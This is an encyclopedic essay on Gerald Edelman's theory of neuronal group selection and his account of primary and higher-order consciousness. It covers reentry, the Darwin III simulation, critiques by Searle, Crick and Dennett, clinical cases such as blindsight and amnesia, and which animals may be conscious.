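# Gerald Edelman's The Remembered Present and his theory of primary and higher-order consciousness

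## The theory of the brain on which the book rests

In *The Remembered Present* (1989), the American biologist Gerald Edelman (1929–2014) set out a biological theory of consciousness. He argued that primary consciousness, an awareness of the present scene, arises when a memory shaped by an animal's needs exchanges signals with the animal's current perception. He held that language and a concept of self add a second kind, higher-order consciousness. His explanation of both kinds rests on his account of how brains develop and learn, the theory of neuronal group selection (TNGS), which he also called neural Darwinism.

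Edelman worked in immunology before he turned to the brain, and in 1972 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for his work on the structure of antibodies. He helped to show that the body already holds millions of different antibodies and multiplies the ones that fit an invading molecule. Immunologists had supposed that an antibody moulds itself around the invader. *Darwin's neuroscientist* (Seth, 2014), an obituary by a younger colleague, traces the principles of variation and selection from this work through the rest of his career. The neurologist Oliver Sacks, an admirer, describes in *The New York Review of Books* how Edelman then looked for a similar process in the brain. Edelman presented an early version of the theory in a 1978 essay, and three books followed: *Neural Darwinism* (1987), on how brains sort what they perceive; *Topobiology* (1988), on how embryos take shape;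 and *The Remembered Present*, which extends the theory to consciousness.

### Selection, value and reentry

Edelman's (1993) review article *Neural Darwinism*, which shares its title with the 1987 book, starts from two observations. The fine wiring of nervous systems varies between individuals far more than any machine built to current engineering standards could tolerate. The world also does not reach a newborn animal already divided into objects and events, so the animal must inherit or create the categories that matter to it. In Edelman's view, a computer needs exact wiring and signals whose meaning someone has fixed in advance. He concluded that the brain works on other principles, and that the variation in its wiring is the raw material of learning.

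Developmental selection produces that material. Genes fix the general plan of a brain region but not each connection in it. Cells divide, migrate, stick to one another, and put out and withdraw fibres, and in some regions up to 70 percent of the cells die. Activity in the growing tissue influences which structures last. The result is a "primary repertoire" of neuronal groups. A neuronal group is a set of strongly interconnected neurons that acts together, and in the TNGS selection acts on the group rather than the single cell. *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (1 of 6)* (Fehlinger, 2000), a programmer's essay that quotes Edelman's books with page numbers, gives the size of a group in *The Remembered Present* as 50 to 10,000 neurons. No two groups are identical, yet many can do roughly the same job, a property Edelman called degeneracy. It lets a brain deal with unforeseen signals,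 because some group will respond to them more or less well.

Experiential selection then continues for the rest of the animal's life. The anatomy changes little, but behaviour strengthens some synapses (the junctions between neurons) and weakens others. Groups of neurons whose responses helped the animal become more likely to respond to similar signals later, and these favoured groups and circuits make up a "secondary repertoire".

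Selection of this kind needs a standard of success, which Edelman called value. A value is an inherited bias towards some outcomes over others, such as warmth over cold or food over hunger. These biases are carried by systems in the brainstem and the limbic system, older structures that regulate appetite, heartbeat and other bodily functions. Fibres from these systems spread across the cortex and release chemicals that alter how readily synapses change. Values make some results of behaviour matter more than others, but they do not specify the animal's categories, which have to come from experience.

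The remaining part of the theory explains how areas of the brain coordinate their activity. Much of the cortex consists of maps, sheets of neurons whose points correspond to points on a sensory surface such as the retina or the skin, or to points on another map. Human visual cortex alone has more than thirty, with different maps responding to colour, motion or form, and anatomists have found no master map that combines the results. Yet people see one red ball rolling, rather than redness, roundness and motion separately. Neuroscientists call the question of how the brain combines these features the binding problem. Edelman's answer was reentry, the ongoing, parallel exchange of signals between maps along large numbers of reciprocal connections. When an object activates groups in two maps at once, the connections between those groups tend to strengthen, and each map's activity begins to shape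 the other's. Sacks quotes Edelman's comparison of reentry to a string quartet whose players are connected by a hundred thousand wires and keep together without a conductor.

Edelman insisted that reentry differs from feedback. A thermostat compares the actual temperature with the desired one and sends a correction along a fixed path. Reentry has many paths, no preferred direction and no function laid down in advance, and it can produce responses that neither map would have produced alone. Edelman also held that perception depends on movement. He therefore thought the smallest arrangement capable of real categorization was a "global mapping", a shifting loop of sensory and motor maps that also includes the cerebellum and other structures outside the cortex.

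On this view, to remember is to categorize again, under present conditions, with a brain that earlier categorizations have altered. Memory therefore cannot be a store of records. An encounter changes synaptic strengths, and a similar signal later activates a similar, though seldom identical, pattern of neuronal groups. This makes memory less precise but allows it to generalize. The second part of Fehlinger's essay connects this idea to the title of the 1989 book, since if all perception depends on past categorization, the present is always to some extent remembered.

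### Sight and touch in Darwin III

Edelman's group tested whether these parts could work together by simulating them on a supercomputer. Darwin III, the automaton that *The Remembered Present* describes, sits still in a simulated world. It has one movable eye and a four-jointed arm, with touch sensors on the last segment and simulated neurons that register how the joints bend. Objects of various shapes move past at random, sometimes within reach. The programmers specified the anatomy and the rules by which synapses change, but gave Darwin III no instructions for tracking, reaching or sorting.

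They did build in low-level values. One was that seeing is better than not seeing. When the centre of the retina became strongly stimulated in the simulation, the synapses active just beforehand changed in strength, since they might have caused the improvement. Another value favoured more pressure on the arm over less. At first the eye and arm moved in all directions, but with experience the eye came to follow objects and the arm came to reach for its targets.

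Categorization came from what Edelman called a classification couple, the smallest unit that reentry can form. It consists of two maps that receive independent signals and connect to each other in both directions. In Darwin III, one network responded to local visual features. The other responded to the bending of the joints as the arm's last segment traced an object's outline, which it tended to do because the preference for pressure drew it to edges. When a striped, bumpy object appeared, the stripes activated certain groups in the visual network, and the bumps, through the movements of tracing, activated certain groups in the other. Reentrant connections linked the two sets of responses, so that the combination came to act as a unit. Edelman's group gave Darwin III eight trials with each of 55 objects and counted how often it responded by flailing its arm. The counts separated the striped,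 bumpy objects from those that were smooth or unstriped.

No two versions of the automaton behaved identically, but versions with similar values tended towards similar categories. When the values were removed, their behaviour no longer converged. Edelman called this the most striking result, in a passage quoted in the third part of Fehlinger's essay. The result shows that a system of this design needs values, but it doesn't show that brains use them as he proposed. Edelman acknowledged that choices in designing the networks and the stimuli might have accidentally introduced a bias, and that the automaton's world was so simple that it was difficult to compare with real animals. Partly for those reasons, his group moved on to a wheeled robot in a real room.

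Edelman did not regard Darwin III, or any of the processes described so far, as conscious. The philosopher John Searle stresses in his review for The New York Review of Books that by perceptual categorization Edelman does not mean a conscious perceptual experience. A system can sort signals into useful kinds without being conscious. Consciousness requires further machinery, above all a value-category memory, a conceptual record of which perceptual categories have gone with which values.

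### The evidence for groups and reentry

Edelman's theory predicts that neuronal groups exist, and he wrote that it should be abandoned if this prediction failed. The main evidence in his 1993 article came from recordings of cat visual cortex. Charles Gray and Wolf Singer had shown cats a moving bar while recording the firing of single neurons and the local field potential, a measure of the summed activity of nearby cells. The two oscillated together at about 40 Hz, and only while the bar was present. Two different objects produced two separate patterns of correlation. Edelman took the agreement between single cells and their neighbours as direct evidence of a group. Later experiments found correlated oscillations in the two cerebral hemispheres, which disappeared when the experimenters cut the callosal fibres joining the hemispheres. Edelman considered this direct evidence of reentry.

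Experiments on touch gave the theory a different kind of support. When researchers cut a nerve in a monkey's hand, or repeatedly stimulated the same patch of skin, the boundaries of the hand's map in the cortex moved. The boundaries were sharp to within one or two cell diameters both before and after the change, although the incoming fibres spread much more widely. Edelman argued that if neurons competed singly rather than in groups, neurons from either side of a boundary would be intermingled.

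This evidence supports local cooperation and long-range coupling better than it supports the TNGS in particular. Crick and Koch (1990), in *Towards a neurobiological theory of consciousness*, used oscillations in the 40–70 Hz range to explain how the brain binds an object's features in visual awareness, without adopting Edelman's selectional theory. Cutting the callosal fibres abolishes the synchrony between the hemispheres, but Edelman and Gally (2013), in *Reentry*, describe people and animals without an intact callosum as nearly normal. The synchrony can therefore hardly be essential to all behaviour.

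### Objections and replies

The theory met a rough reception. Horace Barlow, a physiologist of vision, reviewed *Neural Darwinism* for *Nature* and asked whether it announced a new era or was a hopeless muddle. Patton and Parisi (1989), in *Brains, computation, and selection*, report that he clearly favoured the latter view. Francis Crick, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA before turning to the brain, published an article titled "Neural Edelmanism". Speaking in San Diego in 1989, he said the book contained "a number of sensible remarks and good ideas", according to The Scientist's *University Briefs*, but warned his audience not to conclude that all of it must be good.

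Two of the complaints were about central claims of the TNGS. Barlow and Crick doubted that neuronal groups exist, and Crick found no worthwhile comparison between natural selection and what happens in a developing brain. Edelman summarized both complaints in *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* (1992), in a passage that the fifth part of Fehlinger's essay reproduces. In support of groups, Edelman could cite the oscillations and the sharp map borders. These are strong evidence that neighbouring neurons often act as a unit, but weaker evidence that selection acts on those units, since neurons might fire together briefly without competing or surviving together.

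Edelman answered the criticism about selection in 1993 with a single sentence, saying that the critics had misunderstood what selection is. Yet the same article concedes the fact behind their complaint, which is that evolution works by differential reproduction, while experiential selection works by "differential amplification", which strengthens existing connections without copying anything. Later writers disagree about how much this matters. *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* accepts that experiments have confirmed functional selection during brain development, but considers the Darwinian name a misnomer because it finds only one round of variation and selection in Edelman's picture, where evolution needs many. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* places the theory halfway between ordinary neural adaptation and a true evolutionary search. By contrast, *Function Forms from the Symmetry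 Between Order and Disorder* answers Crick that the theory needs no replicator, only a varied stock of options from which the organism can choose. That defence seems right about the mechanism, but the Darwinian name is still open to objection. Even the comparison with immunity is looser than it looks, because the body multiplies the antibodies it selects, whereas the brain only strengthens the synapses it selects.

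Crick had a separate worry about reentry. In *The Astonishing Hypothesis* (1994) he remarked that "it is difficult to find a pathway that is not reentrant", and advised using the criterion with care. Edelman and Gally later tightened the definition to two localized populations of excitatory neurons that stimulate each other at the same time, which excludes loops that return to their starting point only after several steps. But they also call reentry ubiquitous in the vertebrate forebrain. This largely concedes Crick's point, because a feature found nearly everywhere cannot by itself distinguish the processes that are conscious. In *The Remembered Present*, however, Edelman ties consciousness to one particular reentrant loop, between value-category memory and current perception, rather than to reentry in general.

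The charge that reentry is simply feedback is usually attributed to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The attribution comes from the journalist John Horgan, who reports in Scientific American's *My Testy Encounter with the Late, Great Gerald Edelman* that Dennett's review of *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* equated the two and called Edelman's model a neural network. Dennett (1992), in *Review of Varela et al. & Edelman*, never mentions feedback. He does write that Edelman's criticisms of connectionism, the study of artificial neural networks, either apply only to its earliest and simplest models or apply to Edelman's own as well. Edelman told Horgan in reply that feedback runs "between two wires" and has a definite function. Metapsychology's *Wider than the Sky*, a review of one of his later books, still described reentry as a complicated form of feedback. The disagreement depends largely on how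 feedback is defined. Reentry is feedback if the term covers any loop in which a system's output returns to affect it, but not if it means only correcting an error along a fixed path.

Dennett's published objections are stronger. He found nothing revolutionary in the theory, since others had proposed Darwinian mechanisms in the brain for years, and he judged Edelman's simulations more rudimentary than rival models that Edelman never mentioned. He also rejected the claim that using pseudo-random numbers keeps the automata from being algorithms. A program that uses such numbers still follows an algorithm. Patton and Parisi make the related point that an algorithm can describe what the brain does without being located inside it, just as no algorithm is located inside a computer's circuits. The untidiness of neurons is therefore not enough to support Edelman's case against the computer as a model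 of the brain.

Dennett argued in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) that nobody would know what reentrant circuits can do until someone built them into complete cognitive architectures as detailed as ACT* or Soar, two computer models of human thought, and put these "through their paces". Edelman also believed that a theory of the brain has to work as a computer simulation, and by 1993 his group had simulated reaching, the sorting of objects, and the binding of colour, form and motion across nine visual areas. Dennett's list of tasks also included building memory structures and coordinating the successive steps of solving a problem, but none of the group's simulations attempted to coordinate such steps.

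## Primary consciousness as a remembered present

Darwin III could sort objects, but Edelman did not think that it experienced them. His theory of consciousness concerns what else a brain needs to have experiences. In *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire*, the more accessible book that followed *The Remembered Present*, he defined primary consciousness as an awareness of the surrounding world, in the form of mental images of what is there now. It does not include a sense of oneself as someone with a past and a future. Searle, who reviewed both books in The New York Review of Books, takes these images to be simple sensations and perceptual experiences. A creature with only primary consciousness can't describe its own experience, and Edelman remarked that it can't construct theories of consciousness either.

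Edelman called the content of primary consciousness a scene, which he defined as a set of categorizations, ordered in space and time, of familiar and unfamiliar events, some of which have no causal connection with others in the same scene. *A Conceptual Model Of Selfhood Viewed Through Systemic Functional Linguistics* (2019), a linguistics blog page that reproduces passages from the 1992 book, includes this definition. People experience a scene as a picture, but Edelman held that the brain contains no picture, only correlations between different kinds of categorization. He also thought that people cannot observe primary consciousness by itself, because adults always see the world with higher-order consciousness as well and need it even to describe what primary consciousness does. Introspection is therefore a poor test of the model, which must rest mainly on anatomy, behaviour and evolutionary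 argument.

### How the brain builds a memory of value

In *The Remembered Present*, Edelman wrote the model as a series of formulas, which Fehlinger quotes. The formulas are labels rather than equations. C stands for the neural basis of a categorization, and the brackets contain what the brain is categorizing.

C(W) is the categorization of the outer world. Its input, W, includes signals from the sense organs and also from the muscles and joints, because Edelman thought perception depends on movement. The categorization takes place in areas of the cortex and in the thalamus, a small structure deep in the brain that relays signals from every sense except smell.

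C(I) is the categorization of the body's inner state. Its input, I, comes from hormones, the autonomic nervous system (which controls functions such as heartbeat and digestion), and the hypothalamus (which helps regulate hunger and temperature). Circuits in the limbic system and brainstem handle these signals, and they act more slowly than the cortical circuits.

The brain then compares the two, a step Edelman wrote as C(W)·C(I). For instance, when a hungry animal bites into a fruit, the look and taste of the fruit belong to C(W), and the easing of hunger belongs to C(I). Edelman located the comparison in places such as the hippocampus, the nearby septum, and the cingulate gyri. The hippocampus is a structure in the temporal lobe that is important for forming new memories, and the cingulate gyri are folds of cortex on the inner surface of each hemisphere.

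Finally, the brain categorizes the results of these comparisons, written as C[C(W)·C(I)], where the outer C denotes conceptual categorization. Edelman used "concept" for the brain's sorting of its own activity, which doesn't require language. Perceptual categorization works on signals from the senses, whereas conceptual categorization works on the activity of the global mappings that handle those signals. He assigned conceptual categorization to the temporal lobes, the parietal and frontal cortex, and again the cingulate gyri. These areas retain the results as the value-category memory, which lets an animal respond to a kind of fruit according to how such fruit has affected its hunger before. The memory also requires the brain to put events in order, since the benefit of eating comes after the sight of the food. In Fehlinger's account, a delay loop through the hippocampus provides the ordering.

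Edelman called the inner signals "self" and the outer ones "nonself", but his model does not assume self-awareness from the start. Searle explains that the nervous system must distinguish the organism it belongs to from the rest of the world, but does this without a concept of the self. In The New York Review of Books, Sacks compares this to the immune system, which also classifies things as self or not self without thinking about itself. In a 2000 book, Edelman and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi called the early signals from the body and the value systems a "protoself". According to the passage that Fehlinger quotes, the brain sorts signals from the world by reference to these early signals. Self-consciousness also requires a concept of the self, which Edelman assigned to higher-order consciousness.

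### The loop that joins memory to perception

On Edelman's account, an animal with everything described so far would still have no conscious experience if it lacked what he called the key reentrant loop. This set of pathways connects the value-category memory to the maps that are categorizing current signals from smell, taste, sight, hearing, touch and the sense of the body's position. In *A theory of consciousness*, an interview recorded in 2005, Edelman placed the sensory end of the loop towards the back of the brain and the memory end further forward.

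In Edelman's account, primary consciousness evolved through three developments. First, the cortex developed so that its conceptual functions could link strongly to the limbic system. Second, that link produced a value-category memory. He called these two developments necessary but not sufficient. The third was the reentrant loop, and he held that its appearance provided a sufficient means for primary consciousness. He must have meant that the loop makes a brain conscious if the other parts are already there, because without the memory it would have nothing to connect to perception. Searle instead lists six conditions, including learning, the distinction between self and nonself, and the ordering of events in time, but his list also ends with the loop.

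In this loop, current perception, which Edelman described as free of value, must interact with a memory dominated by value before it makes any lasting change to that memory. Edelman called this "bootstrapping". The order matters because the animal does not yet know what a new event will lead to. A rustle in the grass may turn out to be a meal, a predator or nothing, and until the animal finds out, it can judge the rustle only by the values of similar past events. If the new perception altered the memory first, the animal would be judging the event partly by a memory of the event itself. Fehlinger, drawing on the 2000 book, puts the time from the first sampling of the senses to a settled response at a couple of hundred milliseconds.

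The present is "remembered" in the sense that a memory of earlier matches between category and value holds the scene together and makes some parts of it matter more than others. The scene contains only what is happening now. Edelman wrote that an event has generally left primary consciousness by the time it begins to alter this memory.

Edelman compared primary consciousness to a beam of light in a dark room. The animal is aware only of what falls within the beam. It can have long-term memories and act on them, but it generally cannot be aware of them or use them to plan an extended future. In the Discover interview *What Makes You Uniquely "You"?*, Edelman said that such an animal might remember the interviewer and run away, but would not spend the time between meetings working out how to get him. In the 2005 recordings, however, he allowed that an animal with a remembered present could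 plan ahead "to some degree".

### A sound, a shadow and a predator

Edelman thought scenes were useful because they connect events that are not causally related in the outside world. Two such events can still signal danger or reward to an animal with a particular history. Suppose an antelope is drinking at a pool when stones clatter down a distant slope and, at the same moment, a cloud dims the light. Neither event caused the other. A leopard then attacks, and the antelope barely escapes.

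During the attack, the antelope's cortex and thalamus produce C(W) by categorizing the clatter, the dimming and the leopard. Its limbic system and brainstem produce C(I) by registering a racing heart and a surge of stress hormones. The hippocampus and connected areas compare the two, and conceptual areas of the cortex categorize the result. The antelope's value-category memory now links the combination of clatter and dimming with danger.

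Some weeks later, stones fall again as another cloud passes. Auditory maps categorize the clatter and visual maps independently categorize the dimming. Neither signal is strong or alarming in itself. Through the key reentrant loop, both interact with the value-category memory while they are still current. The memory combines the two categorizations in one scene, which is threatening because of their past association with the attack. The antelope runs, although there is no leopard. The harmless outcome alters the memory only afterwards, perhaps weakening the association a little. Edelman's point was that an event's importance depends on the animal's own history as well as on physical properties such as loudness or brightness, so an antelope that had never met a leopard at the pool would have kept drinking.

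Without the loop, an antelope could still categorize the clatter and the dimming. It could also form a value-category memory and presumably learn to avoid things that had hurt it. But Edelman held that the antelope could not link its perceptions into an ongoing scene.

The difference is harder to detect in behaviour than this suggests. Darwin III learned to respond to stripes and bumps in combination, and a slightly larger device of the same type could presumably learn to react when a certain sound and a certain change of light occur together. So running from the pool doesn't show that the antelope had a scene in mind. A conscious animal should cope much better with new combinations, but only as a difference of degree, because Edelman's scene covers all the senses at once and any number of unrelated events, while Darwin III's stripes and bumps belonged to a single object.

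Neurological patients offer more direct evidence. Sacks describes people with blindsight, who have damage to the primary visual areas on both sides of the brain and insist that they see nothing, yet can often "guess" correctly what is in front of them. He also had a patient who could not consciously recognize anyone but often guessed the identity of faces correctly. Sacks concludes that perceptual categorization has survived in these patients, and that only the final process, in which reentrant loops combine memory with current perception, has failed. These cases support Edelman's claim that categorization can occur without consciousness, but they give weaker support to his claim that consciousness depends on the loop. In blindsight the known damage is to the primary visual areas, not to a pathway between perception and value-category memory. Other theories of consciousness can also explain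 the loss of awareness, for example if the surviving signals are too weak or fail to reach some other part of the brain.

### Searle's objection

Searle called the theory the most thorough and profound attempt he had seen in the neurobiological literature to deal with consciousness, but he thought it left out the main thing it was supposed to explain.

Edelman accepted that his theory specifies every component, from perceptual categorization and memory to value and reentry, by its structure and function, and that none of the components is supposed to be conscious already. Searle starts from this point and adds the premise that a brain could have all of these features, including the reentrant connections, and still feel nothing. If so, describing the features does not explain why a brain that has them is conscious. Edelman says that the reentrant loop is sufficient for consciousness but gives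 no reason why it should be.

Searle then considers how the loop could be related to consciousness. He rejects the view that being conscious simply is having these physical features, because a brain might have them and be unconscious. The features must therefore cause consciousness, and he thinks Edelman's talk of necessary and sufficient conditions favours this reading. But the theory must then explain how they cause it. Searle argues that this question would remain even if any brain rich enough to have all this machinery would have to be conscious.

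Searle's argument depends on the premise that a brain could have all the features and feel nothing, but he asserts this without showing it. He has no example of such a brain, only a description that seems to contain no contradiction. People can also imagine water that is not H₂O, even though water is H₂O. If consciousness were identical with the activity of Edelman's loop, any brain with a working loop would be conscious, even if a philosopher could easily imagine otherwise. Searle is therefore too quick to rule out that the loop constitutes consciousness.

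That doesn't establish Edelman's claim, though. Chemists have good reason to identify water with H₂O because the structure of the molecule explains why water freezes, boils and dissolves salt. Edelman would need a comparable reason to identify the loop with feeling, but his account explains how an animal combines and ranks its perceptions without explaining why doing so should feel like anything. Searle's objection therefore shows that Edelman hasn't established that the loop is sufficient for feeling, though the claim could still be true.

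Searle also asks whether brains with these mechanisms are in fact conscious and brains without them are not. Experiments could help answer this, at least in people, who can report what they experience. If damage confined to the loop left perceptual categorization intact but removed awareness in every sense, Edelman's hypothesis would gain a good deal of support, even if nobody could yet explain the connection.

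### Edelman's answers on qualia

Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Searle thinks the word is misleading because it suggests that qualia are only one part of consciousness, which a theory might set aside. In his view, every conscious state has some felt quality, so the problem of qualia is the whole problem of consciousness.

According to Searle, Edelman said in *The Remembered Present* that science cannot tell us why warm feels warm and that we should not ask it to. Searle replied that a neuroscience of consciousness should tell us exactly this, by identifying the features of the brain that cause us to be conscious at all and those that cause particular states, such as seeing red or feeling warm. Edelman's answer has some force if the demand is for an ultimate reason, which no science provides. Physicists, for example, do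 not explain why the most basic laws hold. But Edelman presented the link between reentry and feeling as a product of evolution and anatomy, not as a basic law of nature, so it is reasonable to ask how it works.

Searle found a different answer in *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire*, where, on his reading, Edelman argued that no two people have the same qualia and that science, which deals in generalities, cannot account for such individual differences. Searle pointed out that everyone also has different fingerprints, and this has not prevented a scientific account of skin. An explanation of how brain processes cause pain could likewise ignore the small differences between one person's pain and another's. This rejoinder succeeds because individual variation makes it harder to predict exactly what someone will feel but does not prevent us from explaining why people feel anything.

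The 1992 book also makes a more positive suggestion, which Searle does not discuss, that qualia may be usefully viewed as forms of higher-order categorization, as relations that a person can report to the self and, less satisfactorily, to others. This creates a difficulty for Edelman's account of primary consciousness, because an animal without a concept of self cannot report anything to itself. Edelman wrote only that if such animals have qualia, they cannot report them and observers can only infer them from behaviour. He thus claimed that the loop was sufficient for primary consciousness while leaving open whether an animal with only that kind of consciousness has qualia. On Searle's view that makes no sense, since a state without any felt quality would not be conscious. Edelman later dropped the reservation, telling Discover that animals could construct qualia, which he now equated with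 discriminations, once the link between perception and memory had evolved.

His best-known reply came in a 2003 paper, excerpted in the University at Buffalo's *Edelman (2003) quotes* (2009). Edelman argued that nobody should expect a theory of consciousness to give its readers the experience it explains, and wrote that "a theory to account for a hurricane is not a hurricane". A theorist can describe wine tasting in detail from tasters' reports, but the description can't convey the taste, since having an individual's experience requires being that individual.

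Edelman was right about this, and his point answers the objection that a theory must be incomplete if a colour-blind reader could understand it and still not know what red looks like. But Searle had asked a different question, which was how reentrant mechanisms cause states of awareness. Meteorologists can answer the corresponding question about hurricanes. They can show how warm seas, moist air and the Earth's rotation produce a ring of violent wind, and someone who understood the physics could work out that a storm would follow. Nobody can yet work out from Edelman's circuit that a feeling would follow, so Searle's question remains unanswered.

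Edelman's loop does explain why separate sensations belong to one scene, why some stand out, and why an animal's awareness might not extend beyond the present. Someone who accepts Searle's objection can accept these explanations, because they concern how experience is organized, and Searle was asking why there is experience at all. Seth credits Edelman with trying to link properties of experience to brain mechanisms when others were looking only for brain activity that accompanies consciousness.

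The 2003 paper also takes a position on whether the brain causes consciousness or constitutes it. Edelman wrote C′ for the reentrant activity of the thalamocortical system and C for the qualia that this activity "entails". C′ causes the animal's actions and further C′ events, while C states carry information but cause nothing. The word "entails" suggests a tighter connection than cause and effect, but Edelman still needed to show why C′ could not occur without C, which was Searle's original question. The position is also hard to reconcile with Edelman's statement in 1992 that consciousness is "not merely an epiphenomenon", a by-product with no effects of its own. The two are consistent only if "consciousness" in the earlier book refers to the neural process rather than to the feeling. On that reading, the reentrant loop helps the antelope escape, and the antelope's fear has no additional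 effect.

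## Higher-order consciousness, and which animals have which kind

In 1992 Edelman defined higher-order consciousness as a thinking subject's recognition of his or her own acts and feelings, and he included in it a model of the person and of the past and future. On his account, the antelope that escaped the leopard could not think about the attack that evening, but a herdsman who had watched it could picture himself at the pool, wonder whether he had been careless, and decide to water his animals somewhere else the next day. Higher-order consciousness adds to primary consciousness without replacing it, so the herdsman still experiences a present scene, but he is also, in Edelman's phrase, "conscious of being conscious".

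### From concepts to a symbol for the self

Edelman thought that concepts came long before words. By his test, which Monserrat translates in *Gerald M. Edelman y su antropología neurológica*, an animal has concepts if it can identify a thing or an action, connect it with another that seems unrelated, and let the connection guide its behaviour even when the original stimulus has gone. Unlike words, such concepts are not conventions, and an animal can form them without a community of speakers. Edelman accepted the evidence that chimpanzees have concepts but found it hard to say which other animals do. This caution is hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory. Primary consciousness requires value-category memory, which is conceptual, so every animal with primary consciousness must have concepts in his sense, and he thought that most mammals probably have primary consciousness.

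The next development came from social life. In *The Biology of Consciousness*, Clancey (1993) reports Edelman's view that some model of the self's interactions with the rest of the world probably had to exist before true speech. Edelman saw signs of such a model in the behaviour of chimpanzees. Speech then required a reshaped vocal tract and two areas of cortex, Broca's and Wernicke's, whose loss disrupts language. In Edelman's account, reentrant connections link these areas to the regions for hearing, movement and concepts, coordinating the production of speech sounds with their categorization.

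Edelman held that meaning comes before grammar, a process he called semantic bootstrapping. A child first links sounds such as "milk", "dog" and "gone" to concepts it already has. Once the vocabulary is large enough, the conceptual areas start to categorize the order of words, just as they categorize other activity in the brain, and syntax develops from there. Edelman therefore rejected the linguist Noam Chomsky's idea that children inherit the rules of a universal grammar. Clancey objects that Edelman never clearly explains how the brain manipulates these word orders, and that a universal grammar might still be a useful description of the result.

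A second reentrant loop connects the conceptual centres with what Edelman called symbolic memory, which consists of words and their meanings. Unlike the loop behind primary consciousness, this one doesn't depend on current perception. An antelope can partly regenerate an image from memory, but it has no symbol with which to call the image up, so present events largely determine what it recalls. The herdsman can use the word "leopard" in his hut, where nothing looks or smells like one. He also has a word for himself, which he has learned from people who address him and hold him responsible for his past actions. When he combines that word with "yesterday" or "tomorrow", the loop activates the matching concepts alongside the present scene, so he can think beyond the remembered present.

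Edelman's readers disagree about whether higher-order consciousness requires language. Sacks, in The New York Review of Books, says that it does not, since apes show some evidence of self-consciousness. Monserrat also places higher-order consciousness before language, but quotes a passage in which Edelman says it requires symbolic memory, of which language is the most developed form. On that reading, an ape that can use some symbols could have a limited higher-order consciousness, and Edelman's later work extended it to animals with semantic abilities, such as chimpanzees. Monserrat objects that higher-order consciousness appears too suddenly in Edelman's account, because Edelman does not explain why symbols and reasoning emerged at all.

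### Patients who have lost their place in time

Clancey also complained that Edelman gave no everyday examples, and asked whether a person needs higher-order consciousness to buy groceries or stalk game. Patients with amnesia offer a better test, because they still have language but have lost much of their past, which language is supposed to make them aware of.

Clancey discusses one such patient, Mr. Baud, whom two French doctors described in 1913. He had lived in a hospital in La Rochelle for thirteen years, but he remembered nothing specific beyond the last twenty seconds. When the doctors asked whether he knew La Rochelle, he replied that he had once gone there to find a pretty woman and had never been back. He said he saw his mistress every Saturday and had last seen her "last Saturday". He used the phrase correctly, but he had no idea what day it was, so it could not refer to any particular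 Saturday. Symbols for the past may be necessary for higher-order consciousness, as Edelman proposed, but they are not enough without a memory of events for them to refer to.

Sacks described a similar patient, Greg F., in "The Last Hippie", published in The New York Review of Books in March 1992. A benign tumour had blinded Greg and damaged his frontal lobes and the memory structures of his temporal lobes, including the hippocampus. He remembered almost nothing that happened after 1970. He could repeat a complicated sentence immediately but forgot it within three minutes. Sacks wrote that for other people the past gives the present its depth, "hence it becomes 'the remembered present'", but that Greg's was flat.

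Edelman meant something slightly different. In his theory, value-category memory shapes the present even of an animal that cannot recall its past as past, and Greg still had something of that kind. His father died in the summer of 1990. When Sacks spoke to him about the death some weeks later, Greg turned pale, and within minutes he had forgotten the conversation. Yet he stopped wanting to go home at weekends, which he had loved, and began to wander his room at night, saying that he had lost something. In Edelman's sense, then, Greg had a remembered present but had lost most of his ability to think beyond it. Although The New York Review of Books listed *The Remembered Present* first among the works under review, Sacks mentions Edelman only twice, and the essay does not assess his theory.

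Greg's case supports the distinction between the two kinds of consciousness, but it also shows that higher-order consciousness is not a single ability. He made puns and could judge his own situation, remarking in 1979 that his was "not much of a life". In 2016, Evelina Fedorenko and Rosemary Varley reviewed cases of severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, and found that some patients can still do arithmetic, solve logical problems and work out what another person believes. However, a 2025 clinical review, *Do some people with a prolonged disorder of consciousness experience pain?*, describes self-awareness as largely dependent on preserved language. The patients with aphasia had all learned language before they lost it, so their cases do not refute Edelman's claim that people need symbols to acquire a concept of self, but they make it unlikely that adults need working speech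 areas to keep that concept.

Edelman also applied his theory to mental illness and suggested that schizophrenia may be a "disease of reentry". If communication between maps fails, he argued, one kind of perception may dominate the others and produce hallucinations, or words may lose their coordination with concepts and images. Later findings broadly fit this idea. In 1995 Karl Friston and Chris Frith independently proposed that schizophrenia is a disorder of connection between brain regions. Patients tend to show a weaker 40 Hz brain response to clicks repeated at that rate, and imaging studies find that the thalamus is coupled more weakly with the prefrontal cortex but more strongly with sensory and motor areas. But these differences are between group averages, and similar ones occur in bipolar disorder. The results support disturbed communication in general but don't show that the particular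 loops in Edelman's model have failed.

### Humans as the reference case

Edelman started from people because they can describe what they experience. In the 2005 interview he remarked that one could argue forever about whether a table, a lizard or a dog is conscious. People accept that other people are conscious, he said, because their nervous systems share an origin and a plan, and because they can compare experiences in language. Once researchers know which brain structures accompany reported experience, they can look for those structures, and for behaviour that seems to depend on them, in animals that can't report their experience.

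Experimenters have since found ways for animals to report what they see without speech. In 1995 Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. The monkeys could reach accurately for lights in the affected half of their visual field. But when they could also signal "no light", they did so for those same lights, much as a human patient with blindsight would deny seeing them. In 2020 Andreas Nieder's group trained two crows to signal whether they had seen a very faint stimulus. A coloured cue indicated how to respond only after a delay, so the birds could not prepare the movement in advance. During the delay, the activity of many neurons matched the crow's later report rather than whether the stimulus had appeared. A trained response is a weaker form of report than speech, since an animal might learn to give it without consciously experiencing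 anything. But the crow result is hard to dismiss, because scientists use the same kind of evidence to study conscious vision in people.

### Snakes, lobsters and a date for consciousness

In *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire*, Edelman was reasonably sure that chimpanzees have primary consciousness, and thought that most mammals and some birds probably do. He based this on anatomy, arguing that the key loop needs a cortex or something equivalent. He included snakes only tentatively, because he speculated that a cold-blooded animal's chemistry might be too unstable to sustain the link between value and memory. He excluded lobsters. He estimated that, if this was right, consciousness is about 300 million years old.

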